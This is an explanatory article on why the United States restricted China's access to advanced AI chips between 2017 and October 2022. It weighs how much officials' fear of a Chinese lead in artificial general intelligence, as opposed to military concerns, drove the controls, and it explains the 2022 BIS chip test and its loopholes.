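# Washington's fear of a Chinese lead in artificial general intelligence, and US chip strategy since 2022

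## The terms and the argument behind the fear of coming second

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced computer chips that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. The Biden administration began the controls, tightened them over the next two years, and in January 2025 issued a worldwide licensing plan that nobody enforced. The Trump administration abandoned that plan, reopened some chip sales to China, and in November 2026 turned to the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

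Officials have defended these measures on several grounds, most of them familiar from earlier disputes over military technology. A newer motive is the belief among some officials and analysts that AI as capable as people might arrive soon, that the first country to have it could gain a lasting advantage over all others, and that China might be that country. It is hard to tell how much this belief shaped chip policy, because the same controls serve other purposes just as well.

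### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed definition more exact than that. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one early definition to a 1997 discussion of international security, which described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

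Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead used a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted human intelligence tests to measure ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that even this definition does not settle whether a system that performs well only when prompted should count.

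These differences move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone. Both figures appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND staff checked it. The study also separates the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in ordinary products and its effect on a whole economy. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across the sector. An official who expects AGI to first exist by 2030 might want emergency measures, while a colleague who agrees on every fact but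 is thinking of AGI's effect on the whole economy might see no hurry. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' advice varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the warning time they thought they had.

Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

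In Washington, "superintelligence" can now also mean AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers the executive branch's own documents. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the order cannot change the definition of AI that Congress wrote into law in 2020, but that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes Trump telling the United Nations a week before the order that whoever wins superintelligence wins, by which he meant AI in general. Since then, an American official's talk of "winning superintelligence" has been poor evidence that the official expects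 machines to surpass humanity.

### Compute, chips and licences

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a model processes enormous quantities of data while software adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the model's errors. This work splits into many simple calculations that can happen at once, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips. Developers link thousands of these chips together and run them for months. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Barath Harithas estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs. He adds that a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030.

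Demand grows this fast because each doubling of compute yields roughly the same fractional improvement, an empirical regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Steady progress therefore requires compute to keep multiplying. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their day, has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

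Running a trained model, which is called inference, also requires chips. Each answer takes computation, and much more of it when the model reasons at length or carries out tasks for its user. A country with few chips might train a strong model but be unable to run many copies of it.

No country makes these chips alone. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the specialised memory. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. American and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. China also designs and manufactures AI chips, but its factories have had to rely on older deep ultraviolet machines, and they compensate by exposing a pattern in several passes.

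A chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain with so few suppliers that a government can deny it to others. Two of the tightest, EUV machines and advanced manufacturing, are outside the United States, so Washington has to persuade allies or apply its own law to foreign goods made with American technology. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, writes in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the 2022 measures dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest.

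The United States carries out this strategy through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology and says which destinations, buyers and uses require permission. A company that wants to ship a listed chip applies to BIS and names the buyer and the intended use. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application before the government approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. For some destinations the rules set a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement is close to a ban. The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body through which the president, the national security adviser and their staff set strategy and settle disputes between departments. It does not issue licences. BIS writes the legal text, but the reasoning behind a rule may be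 recorded in NSC papers that stay secret for decades. The national security adviser's role also extends beyond chips, and an order of January 2025 in the Federal Register made the adviser one of three officials in charge of drafting a national AI plan.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for keeping chips from China on account of AGI runs as follows.

1. AGI is near, perhaps only a few years away.
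2. AI will speed up AI research, so progress will accelerate once machines can do most of the work.
3. The first country to reach that point will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over every rival.
4. Compute largely decides who gets there first.
5. The United States can deny compute to China.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls a belief built on the first three steps the "dominance doctrine". The rest of the argument comes from Harithas, who argues that export controls are about AI far more than semiconductors, and that strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty".

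The evidence for the first step is that forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to, though they still disagree about when. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. Some heads of AI companies expected it within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues treat the shared shift toward earlier dates as a real signal but the dates themselves as unreliable, since no forecaster has a track record of predicting something that has never happened.

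Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of accelerating research may already be visible in how much AI engineers now rely on coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. This reliance does not show that the gains will compound, because research also needs experiments, which require chips and electricity that faster ideas alone do not supply. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI would help design better chips and speed up their production.

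The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. Supporters of this step imagine missile defences that cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that disable its means of retaliation, and vast coordinated swarms of drones. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures open to a nuclear power. A state would also have to procure and produce new weapons before they could change the balance of power. Finally, the step assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it, and if nobody can, coming first brings no advantage.

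### What a six-month lead is worth

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every four months. The leader is then more capable by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time, which is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8.

Now suppose that beyond a threshold AI does enough of the research to cut the doubling time to two months. The leader crosses first and grows at the new pace while the follower is still growing at the old one. When the follower reaches the threshold six months later, the leader is 2^(6/2), or 8, times ahead. From then on both double every two months, so the leader stays 8 times ahead and the lag is still six months.

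Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine as holding that any gap could only grow once AI does the research. The multiple by which the leader is ahead can keep growing if the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the follower's lag in time need not grow. For the lead to bring lasting dominance, either the leader must use that time to stop the follower, or the follower must be unable to repeat what the leader did.

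Some supporters openly accept the first option. A leader could shut down rival AI programmes by threat or force, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because months could separate roughly human-level systems from far stronger ones. But a government would have to recognise its advantage, turn it into usable weapons and confront a nuclear power before its rival caught up. The rival would also react, and Triolo warns in the Cairo Review that uncertainty about who is ahead could prompt attacks on data centres or a Chinese move against Taiwan.

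The second option depends on chips. If the follower lacks the compute to run its own automated research, its path no longer resembles the leader's and the lag can widen. Export controls then not only delay China but also create a difference between the two paths that the arithmetic leaves out. Espionage can narrow the lag, because a rival that steals a model or a method can skip much of the path.

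How well denial works also depends on when AGI arrives. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China fewer than 5 million. He still judged that China could gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used around 100,000 GPUs, and perhaps several times that number. In his view, national totals matter less than how many chips one laboratory can concentrate. He expected the controls to constrain China later, when a single model needs millions of chips. This is hard to square with the first step of the argument. China may already have enough chips to compete for AGI if it is very near. A later arrival would give the controls time to work, but it would also give China time to build its own industry or find methods that need less compute.

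### A case for controls without AGI

A weaker case for the same policy does not depend on any of the first three steps. A person who thinks AGI is a fantasy can still object to selling China's armed forces the best chips for simulating nuclear weapons, sorting surveillance images or guiding drones. This case requires only that advanced chips improve such systems and that the United States can withhold some of those chips. The benefit is also smaller, because the policy would only make improvements to a rival's weapons slower or more expensive.

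Triolo writes that Washington has mostly justified the controls by pointing to supercomputers that could model weapons and to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. He finds this justification weak because the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. Defenders of the controls can answer that a chip does not stay with its first buyer, and that American licensing officers can do little to check who uses it later.

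The military case can require a stricter embargo than the AGI case. Some military work needs only a modest number of chips, so even a small leak could defeat the purpose. Under the AGI case, leaks are tolerable as long as they never add up to a cluster big enough for a frontier model. CSIS likewise says the aim is to raise the price of entry, not to achieve a perfect embargo. An official could hold both views, or hold one and argue in public from the other, so a speech about weapons simulation does not settle whether the speaker also feared losing a race to AGI.

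## 2017 to 2021: how China and computing power became one policy problem

Washington became seriously alarmed about China's AI ambitions in 2017. Around the same time, researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI were starting to think of compute as something governments could control, though they had no particular country in mind. By 2021 a small group of people in Washington held both ideas. The first Trump administration had also built, for its own reasons, much of the legal machinery they would need.

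### China's plan and its American readers

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Within two weeks, four China specialists published an English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion in 2030.

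China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan contained plenty that could worry a defence analyst. It called AI a strategic technology, set out to win a first-mover advantage for China, and told civilian industry and the armed forces to share research and facilities. It also said AI would help the state track the public's mood and keep society stable.

The plan also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers. It presented the whole effort as a response to developed countries that had already made AI a national strategy. Its goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 do not mention AGI. They concern research standing, industrial output, laws, and the use of AI in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and defence. The research programme did include combined human and machine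 systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Americans looking for a Chinese AGI project could find slight evidence of one there, but the item was part of a long list that also included polar robots and driverless trains.

One of the translators was Paul Triolo, later a critic of the chip controls. The translators' own commentary, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), placed the plan amid a commercial craze for AI. Mid-sized companies were showing off self-driving cars, and the Shanghai metro carried advertisements for English lessons taught by AI. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research institute, republished the translation as part of *In Their Own Words*.

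The public reaction was more dramatic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the 2017 plan. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the Pentagon.

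Several of these people stood to gain a contract or lighter regulation from the warning. They may still have been sincere, but the amount of such talk is a poor measure of how worried anyone was. Their warnings were about markets, weapons and surveillance, and did not depend on the idea of AGI.

### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace.

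The intelligence agencies found no evidence of any such programme, according to the summary of the magazine's account in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", a remark that Transformer repeats.

The pitch already contained the core of the later argument, that China is racing to AGI and the United States must spend heavily to get there first. But it is weak evidence that officials feared a Chinese AGI in 2017. The only official whose verdict is on record did not believe the pitch, and the story became public about nine years later, too late to have shaped the public debate that led to the chip controls.

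### Compute as something to control

People who worried about AI itself came to chips by a different route. In the Cairo Review, Triolo traces that route to Nick Bostrom at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, who asked in early papers what would happen if AI developers shared their work openly or kept it secret. Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage was part of that discussion. Triolo points out that Bostrom was not writing about great-power rivalry, and a single research project could hold such an advantage as easily as a country could.

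The next important work in Triolo's account is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others. He credits it with highlighting compute as a key factor. The report covered misuse of AI by anyone, including criminals and terrorists. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded its rival Anthropic.

Compute appeals to people who want to govern AI because it is easier to control than algorithms or data. Governments cannot recall a published algorithm, and data crosses borders easily. Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, so officials can count them, record who buys them and block their export. A government could use the same controls to make every developer meet safety standards or to hold back a single rival.

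Triolo says that in 2021 and 2022 the focus shifted from misuse in general to China in particular, which he thinks was a mistake. The shift probably started earlier, because by 2020 a Washington think tank was already publishing advice on how to use chips against China.

### A think tank with two concerns

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. The university's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* announced a founding grant of $55 million. The grant came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Two more grants brought the total to about $102 million by August 2021.

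CSET's staff brought the two concerns together. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services and had studied threats to humanity's survival at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Its lead analyst, William Hannas, had been a senior CIA specialist in Chinese science and technology.

Open Philanthropy classed its grant to CSET under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Its reasons, given in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), had little to do with beating China. The foundation thought national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. It feared accidents, arms races and pressure to strike first, and warned that a "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make these dangers much worse. It also worried that CSET might draw government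 attention to AI too soon.

This is in tension with what CSET's scholars later recommended. One could reconcile the two by arguing that a country can slow down and test its systems only if it has a comfortable lead. The counterargument is that a government that acts to secure its lead convinces its rival that there is a race. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written between Joe Biden's election and his inauguration, Open Philanthropy admitted that it often could not tell whether a goal such as tighter regulation, or faster AI development, would do good or harm in the long run.

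The foundation was concerned with "transformative AI", by which it meant software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its case did not depend on AGI. It wrote that even narrow systems might change the world that much in the worst case, for example if Russia and the United States automated parts of their nuclear command and an unintended war followed.

Triolo and Transformer both describe the foundation's money as one way that fear of AGI reached policymakers. (The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.) The connection is real but loose. The foundation recalls in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it gave its early grantees a good deal of freedom and funded many who disagreed about what the risks of AI were. Its reasons for funding a think tank do not show what the scholars there believed, and their papers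 are better evidence.

### Three papers from 2020

Three CSET papers matter most here because each had an author who later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes what the papers recommended.

The earliest, from February, was *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), which was mainly about alliances and proposed ten initiatives for the United States and its partners. Tarun Chhabra was one of its five authors. CSET presented the report as a way to promote liberal democratic values and guard against the use of AI for authoritarian ends. *Agile Alliances* recommended that the United States and its key allies coordinate the terms on which they would export the best AI chips to China, which assumes that at least some exports would continue.

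In April Saif Khan and a co-author recommended controls on the equipment that makes chips, so that China would stay "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". They wanted to restrict the machines rather than ban the chips. The plan would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and its allies stop selling China the machines needed for advanced manufacturing.
2. Chinese factories fall behind, and no Chinese company can produce chips to match Nvidia's.
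3. Chinese AI developers go on buying foreign chips, which keeps the revenue with American companies and their suppliers.
4. Washington and its allies can then set conditions on those sales, or stop them in a crisis.

An immediate ban on chips would give up much of this leverage. Once Washington has cut off supply, it has little left to threaten China with, and every Chinese buyer has a reason to buy domestic chips, even poor ones.

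Khan's plan also makes little sense for someone who expects China to reach AGI within a few years. Under it, Chinese laboratories could have trained models on as many imported chips as they could afford, and the lead in manufacturing equipment would not have stopped them. The plan makes more sense if AI will matter more later and the goal is to be able to withhold chips then.

In his August paper, Ben Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that the United States was probably running out of time to restrain China's access to it. By WIRED's account, the deadline in his argument was the point at which the United States would lose its leverage, not the arrival of AGI. The Chinese government had listed high-end chips among its weaknesses in 2017, and if it built its own industry, the United States would have no chokepoint left to use.

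### The National Security Commission on AI

These ideas soon had official backing. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, as its chair and Matheny among its members. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies.

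The commission recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. This was close to Khan's plan, which also stopped short of banning exports of the chips themselves. The commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced microelectronics. According to WIRED, American officials had already tried for years to keep China one or two generations behind.

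NSCAI made a political and commercial case for working with allies. It warned that Chinese companies were taking market share from Western ones, that Beijing was gaining leverage over countries that depended on its technology, and that digital tools could strengthen repressive governments.

People were already discussing AGI by then. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, and some of its researchers, alarmed by the company's pace, had left to found Anthropic. But WIRED and Transformer, which both look for AGI's influence on the chip controls, cite the commission for its warnings about China and its advice on equipment, not for any forecast of AGI. The military case for controls is enough to support the commission's chip proposals.

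### What the first Trump administration left behind

While the think tanks were writing, the Trump administration was already using export controls against individual Chinese companies. In 2019 the Commerce Department put the telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a special licence to supply. Officials accused Huawei of breaking American sanctions on Iran. Outside experts thought the officials also wanted to weaken Huawei because its 5G networks might give Chinese spies and saboteurs a way into other countries' communications.

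The listing left a large gap because Huawei relied on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the chips it designed, and American export law didn't cover most goods made abroad. In 2020 the department closed the gap by applying a new version of the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chip supply. The rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, was originally meant to keep American know-how out of adversaries' weapons, even when another country built them. TSMC now needed Washington's permission to make a chip for Huawei with American machines or software, even if the chip never entered the United States. TSMC could hardly ignore the rule, because it needed the same American equipment to serve all its other customers.

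Kevin Wolf, an export control official in the Obama administration, told WIRED that the rule covered items that were not sensitive and "had nothing to do with any AI". It gave later officials a tested way to control chips made outside the United States, although Wolf recalled that everybody had expected such an unusual extension of American law to end with Huawei.

The administration also added SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to the Entity List. It brought criminal charges against another Chinese chip company, Fujian Jinhua, though a judge later acquitted it. Most important for what came later, the administration worked with the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its EUV machines to China. This was Khan's plan on a small scale, since China could still buy chips made with EUV machines but not the machines themselves.

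Jake Sullivan, who became Biden's national security adviser in 2021, told the online magazine The Wire China in 2026 that the Trump administration had "pioneered this kind of choke point technology restriction" and that his own colleagues had carried it forward. Sullivan has a reason to stress continuity, because it makes his policy look less radical, but the Dutch block did come before that policy.

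None of these measures depended on a belief in AGI. WIRED attributes them to older concerns about military modernisation, human rights and fair markets, and the targets fit that explanation: a maker of telephone networks, two chip manufacturers, and a machine that prints circuits for phones as well as for AI. The measures also left AI chips largely alone. When Biden took office in January 2021, a Chinese company not on a US blacklist could still buy as many of Nvidia's best processors as it could afford.

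## 2021 to October 2022: the decision to cut China off from advanced AI chips

In 2021 several of the analysts who had proposed using the chip supply chain against China went to work in the White House. They first planned to restrict chipmaking machines, then widened the plan to include the chips themselves. The Commerce Department published the resulting rules on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

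### The analysts take office

Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan came from CSET, and Chris McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on AI. All five joined the NSC or the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Their story comes mainly from The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), whose reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. By that account, the group was told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment during the transition to the Biden administration.

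Jake Sullivan, the new national security adviser, backed them. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with the policy podcast ChinaTalk after he left government, he recalled creating an NSC directorate for technology and national security and treating chip controls as part of his own job. Chhabra became the NSC's coordinator for the subject. Several former officials call him a key architect of the policy because he got the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate.

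As McGuire remembers it, the reasoning was that the government had an opportunity, because the analysts had found a chokepoint and the Trump administration's treatment of Huawei had shown that the legal tools to use it existed. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra's team took the existing laws and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

### From machines to chips

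Khan's 2020 plan would have let China keep buying foreign AI chips so that it stayed dependent on them. The White House plan would instead stop sales of the best AI chips as well as chipmaking machines, and it would use the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from selling China replacements.

One argument for the change is that China was never going to stay dependent on American chips. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* dates Beijing's plan to replace them, backed by more than $100 billion in subsidies, to two years before Trump's first inauguration. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, Chhabra similarly argues that China buys a technology until it can make it, then shuts out the American supplier and competes for its markets abroad. If so, continued sales would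 have given Washington little lasting leverage, and Chinese laboratories would have had the best chips in the meantime.

This argument is weakest on speed, because a government can want domestic chips for years while its companies keep buying better foreign ones. Chhabra accepts that the controls could not stop China from building its own chip industry, but defends them as a way to use the years before China succeeds. Their value therefore depends on how much AI matters in those years.

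Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which the company was preparing to put into full production. China's own factories were still far from making anything comparable.

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Former officials remember him asking for narrow, "surgical" controls, although four people recall his instruction to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general. Sullivan's slogan for the narrow approach was "small yard, high fence", meaning very strict protection for a small number of technologies.

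He gave ChinaTalk three reasons for keeping the yard small. A complete cut-off might provoke severe retaliation, for example through China's hold on rare earth minerals. The administration wanted to restrict technology with real military or strategic uses and leave ordinary consumer trade alone. It also had to win the support of allies, American companies and departments with very different views. The sharpest known clash between Commerce and the White House, over how good a chip Nvidia could still sell to China, did not come until 2023.

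The China plan also influenced policy toward Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border, Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022, eight months before applying it to China's chip supply.

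### The Situation Room exercise

Sometime in 2022, Sullivan assembled officials from across the government for a planning exercise run from the White House Situation Room. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, the exercise covered how an AI arms race with China might unfold, from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI", and how the government would respond.

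This is the most direct evidence linking AGI to the White House of 2022, but it is weak. Planners are supposed to consider unlikely events, and The Verge's list puts AGI last, after the words "possibly even". The account also dates from Trump's second term, when Sullivan was attacking the new administration for selling chips to China. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so the exercise may have come too late to affect the basic decision.

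### August and September 2022

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China responded with warships, missiles and nearly 200 military aircraft around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way. The same month, the administration privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H100 or its predecessor, the A100.

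Sullivan announced the broader goal on 16 September at a technology conference in Washington. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

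To illustrate the difference, suppose each generation of chips lasts two years and is twice as fast as the last. Under a sliding scale that keeps China two generations behind, its companies can always buy chips a quarter as fast as the best. If Washington instead freezes the limit at the speed of today's best chips, Chinese companies can buy faster chips at first. But the permitted chips are only a quarter as fast as the best after four years and an eighth as fast after six, and the gap keeps growing for as long as the limit stays the same. A frozen limit on imports stops working once Chinese factories can make faster chips themselves, so the policy also needed controls on chipmaking machines.

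Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the sliding scale was historically unusual. He said the Western allies had never aimed to keep the Soviet Union a fixed two generations behind during the Cold War. That idea spread after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no rival preparing to fight it. On this view, expecting a military conflict with China is reason enough to want the largest possible lead.

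The speech fits that reading. Sullivan named three families of important technology: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He listed AI under computing, alongside microelectronics and quantum systems, and did not mention AGI. He mentioned the Manhattan Project only to point out that Congress was spending more on chip factories and research than the atomic bomb had cost. He also said the measures against Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

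### The chip test

BIS published the new controls as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The equipment restrictions took effect immediately, on 7 October, followed by those on American citizens and companies on 12 October and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. BIS said it invited public comment only afterwards because countering China's actions was urgent. At a briefing on 13 October, BIS linked the rule to Sullivan's speech and repeated his phrase about the lead, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

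A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at the same time:

- It could exchange data with other chips, memory aside, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from evading the rule by picking whichever precision gives a harmless-looking speed. Chips can work faster on less precise numbers, but 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800.

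Nvidia advertised the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the limit. Its link to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit, so the A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same processing speed and a slower link, and did the same with the H100.

| Chip | Speed × bits (limit 4,800) | Link to other chips, gigabytes per second (limit 600) | Caught by the test? |
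|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800 had more than three times the permitted processing performance and was still legal to sell. Link speed matters because chips training a large model constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. The double test also exempted fast chips that work mostly alone, such as those in gaming computers. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips communicate less, and a slow link then slows training much less than a slow processor would. Sullivan later conceded to ChinaTalk that the criterion "didn't make sense". BIS closed the gap in October 2023.

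BIS set a presumption of denial for chips that met both conditions, and the foreign direct product rule extended the control to chips made abroad, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. Doug O'Laughlin of the research firm SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would sell China no AI chips at all. For the first year, however, Nvidia's workarounds still allowed China to buy some AI chips.

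### Supercomputers, factories and people

A separate control covered supercomputers. BIS defined one as a system that could perform 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and three metres high. Exporters needed a licence for a range of chips and computers if they knew the goods would be used in such a machine in China, or to design or maintain one. About 5,000 A100s in one hall would reach the threshold, so the control could have covered a large AI cluster. BIS seems to have had only a few machines in mind, because it expected the control to add just five licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the controls on chips and the computers containing them.

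The factory controls were broader. BIS added certain chipmaking machines to its list of controlled goods. It also required a licence for any item under American export law, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help make advanced chips at a factory in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined "advanced" in three ways:

- processors and other logic chips made with 14 or 16 nanometre technology or better, or with newer transistors that are not flat
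- flash storage chips with 128 or more layers
- working memory chips at 18 nanometres or below.

These limits also covered many chips for phones and ordinary computers. Factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries could still get licences case by case.

BIS also restricted what "US persons", a category that includes American citizens as well as companies, could do. They now needed a licence to ship, service or help deliver equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories, even when the equipment contained nothing American.

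The rule did not cover model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it, although some later accounts say it did. BIS first included a control on weights in the worldwide licensing plan of January 2025. The chip control also did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries, because it applied to chips being sent to China or transferred within it.

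### Japan and the Netherlands

The equipment controls could not work for long without the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands, home to the toolmakers Tokyo Electron and ASML. Washington had been negotiating for months with both governments, which had been reluctant. Alan Estevez, who oversaw BIS as under secretary of commerce, said in October 2022 that the United States had been willing to go ahead alone "as a down payment" while the talks continued.

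The talks then sped up. In January 2023 Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the US government's guest residence. He gave them a picture of three arrows stitched together, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the American lead, though the three governments kept arguing about which machines and companies to restrict and about repairs to machines already in China.

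Sullivan has since wondered whether he should have used the foreign direct product rule against the allies' equipment from the start. He acknowledged to ChinaTalk that negotiating let China obtain more machines than coercion would have. He still thinks coercion would have been worse in the long run, because it would have given friendly countries a reason to depend less on the United States, but he admits he cannot prove it.

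Japan's reasons differed from Washington's. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Tokyo mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use. He also said Japan was plainly following the United States, because it could accept lost sales more easily than a conflict with Washington.

### How much belief in AGI mattered

The 2022 documents support a military motive and give no sign that officials expected AGI soon. Almost all the evidence that officials were thinking about much more capable AI comes from statements they made years later, after ChatGPT had made such thinking common.

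In October 2022, BIS gave three main reasons for the rule. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to improve its armed forces' planning and autonomous systems, and to monitor its own citizens. BIS repeatedly mentioned AI and China's stated aim of leading the world in it by 2030, but always in connection with these uses. It did not argue that AI was about to become as capable as people or that the first country to build such AI would dominate the rest.

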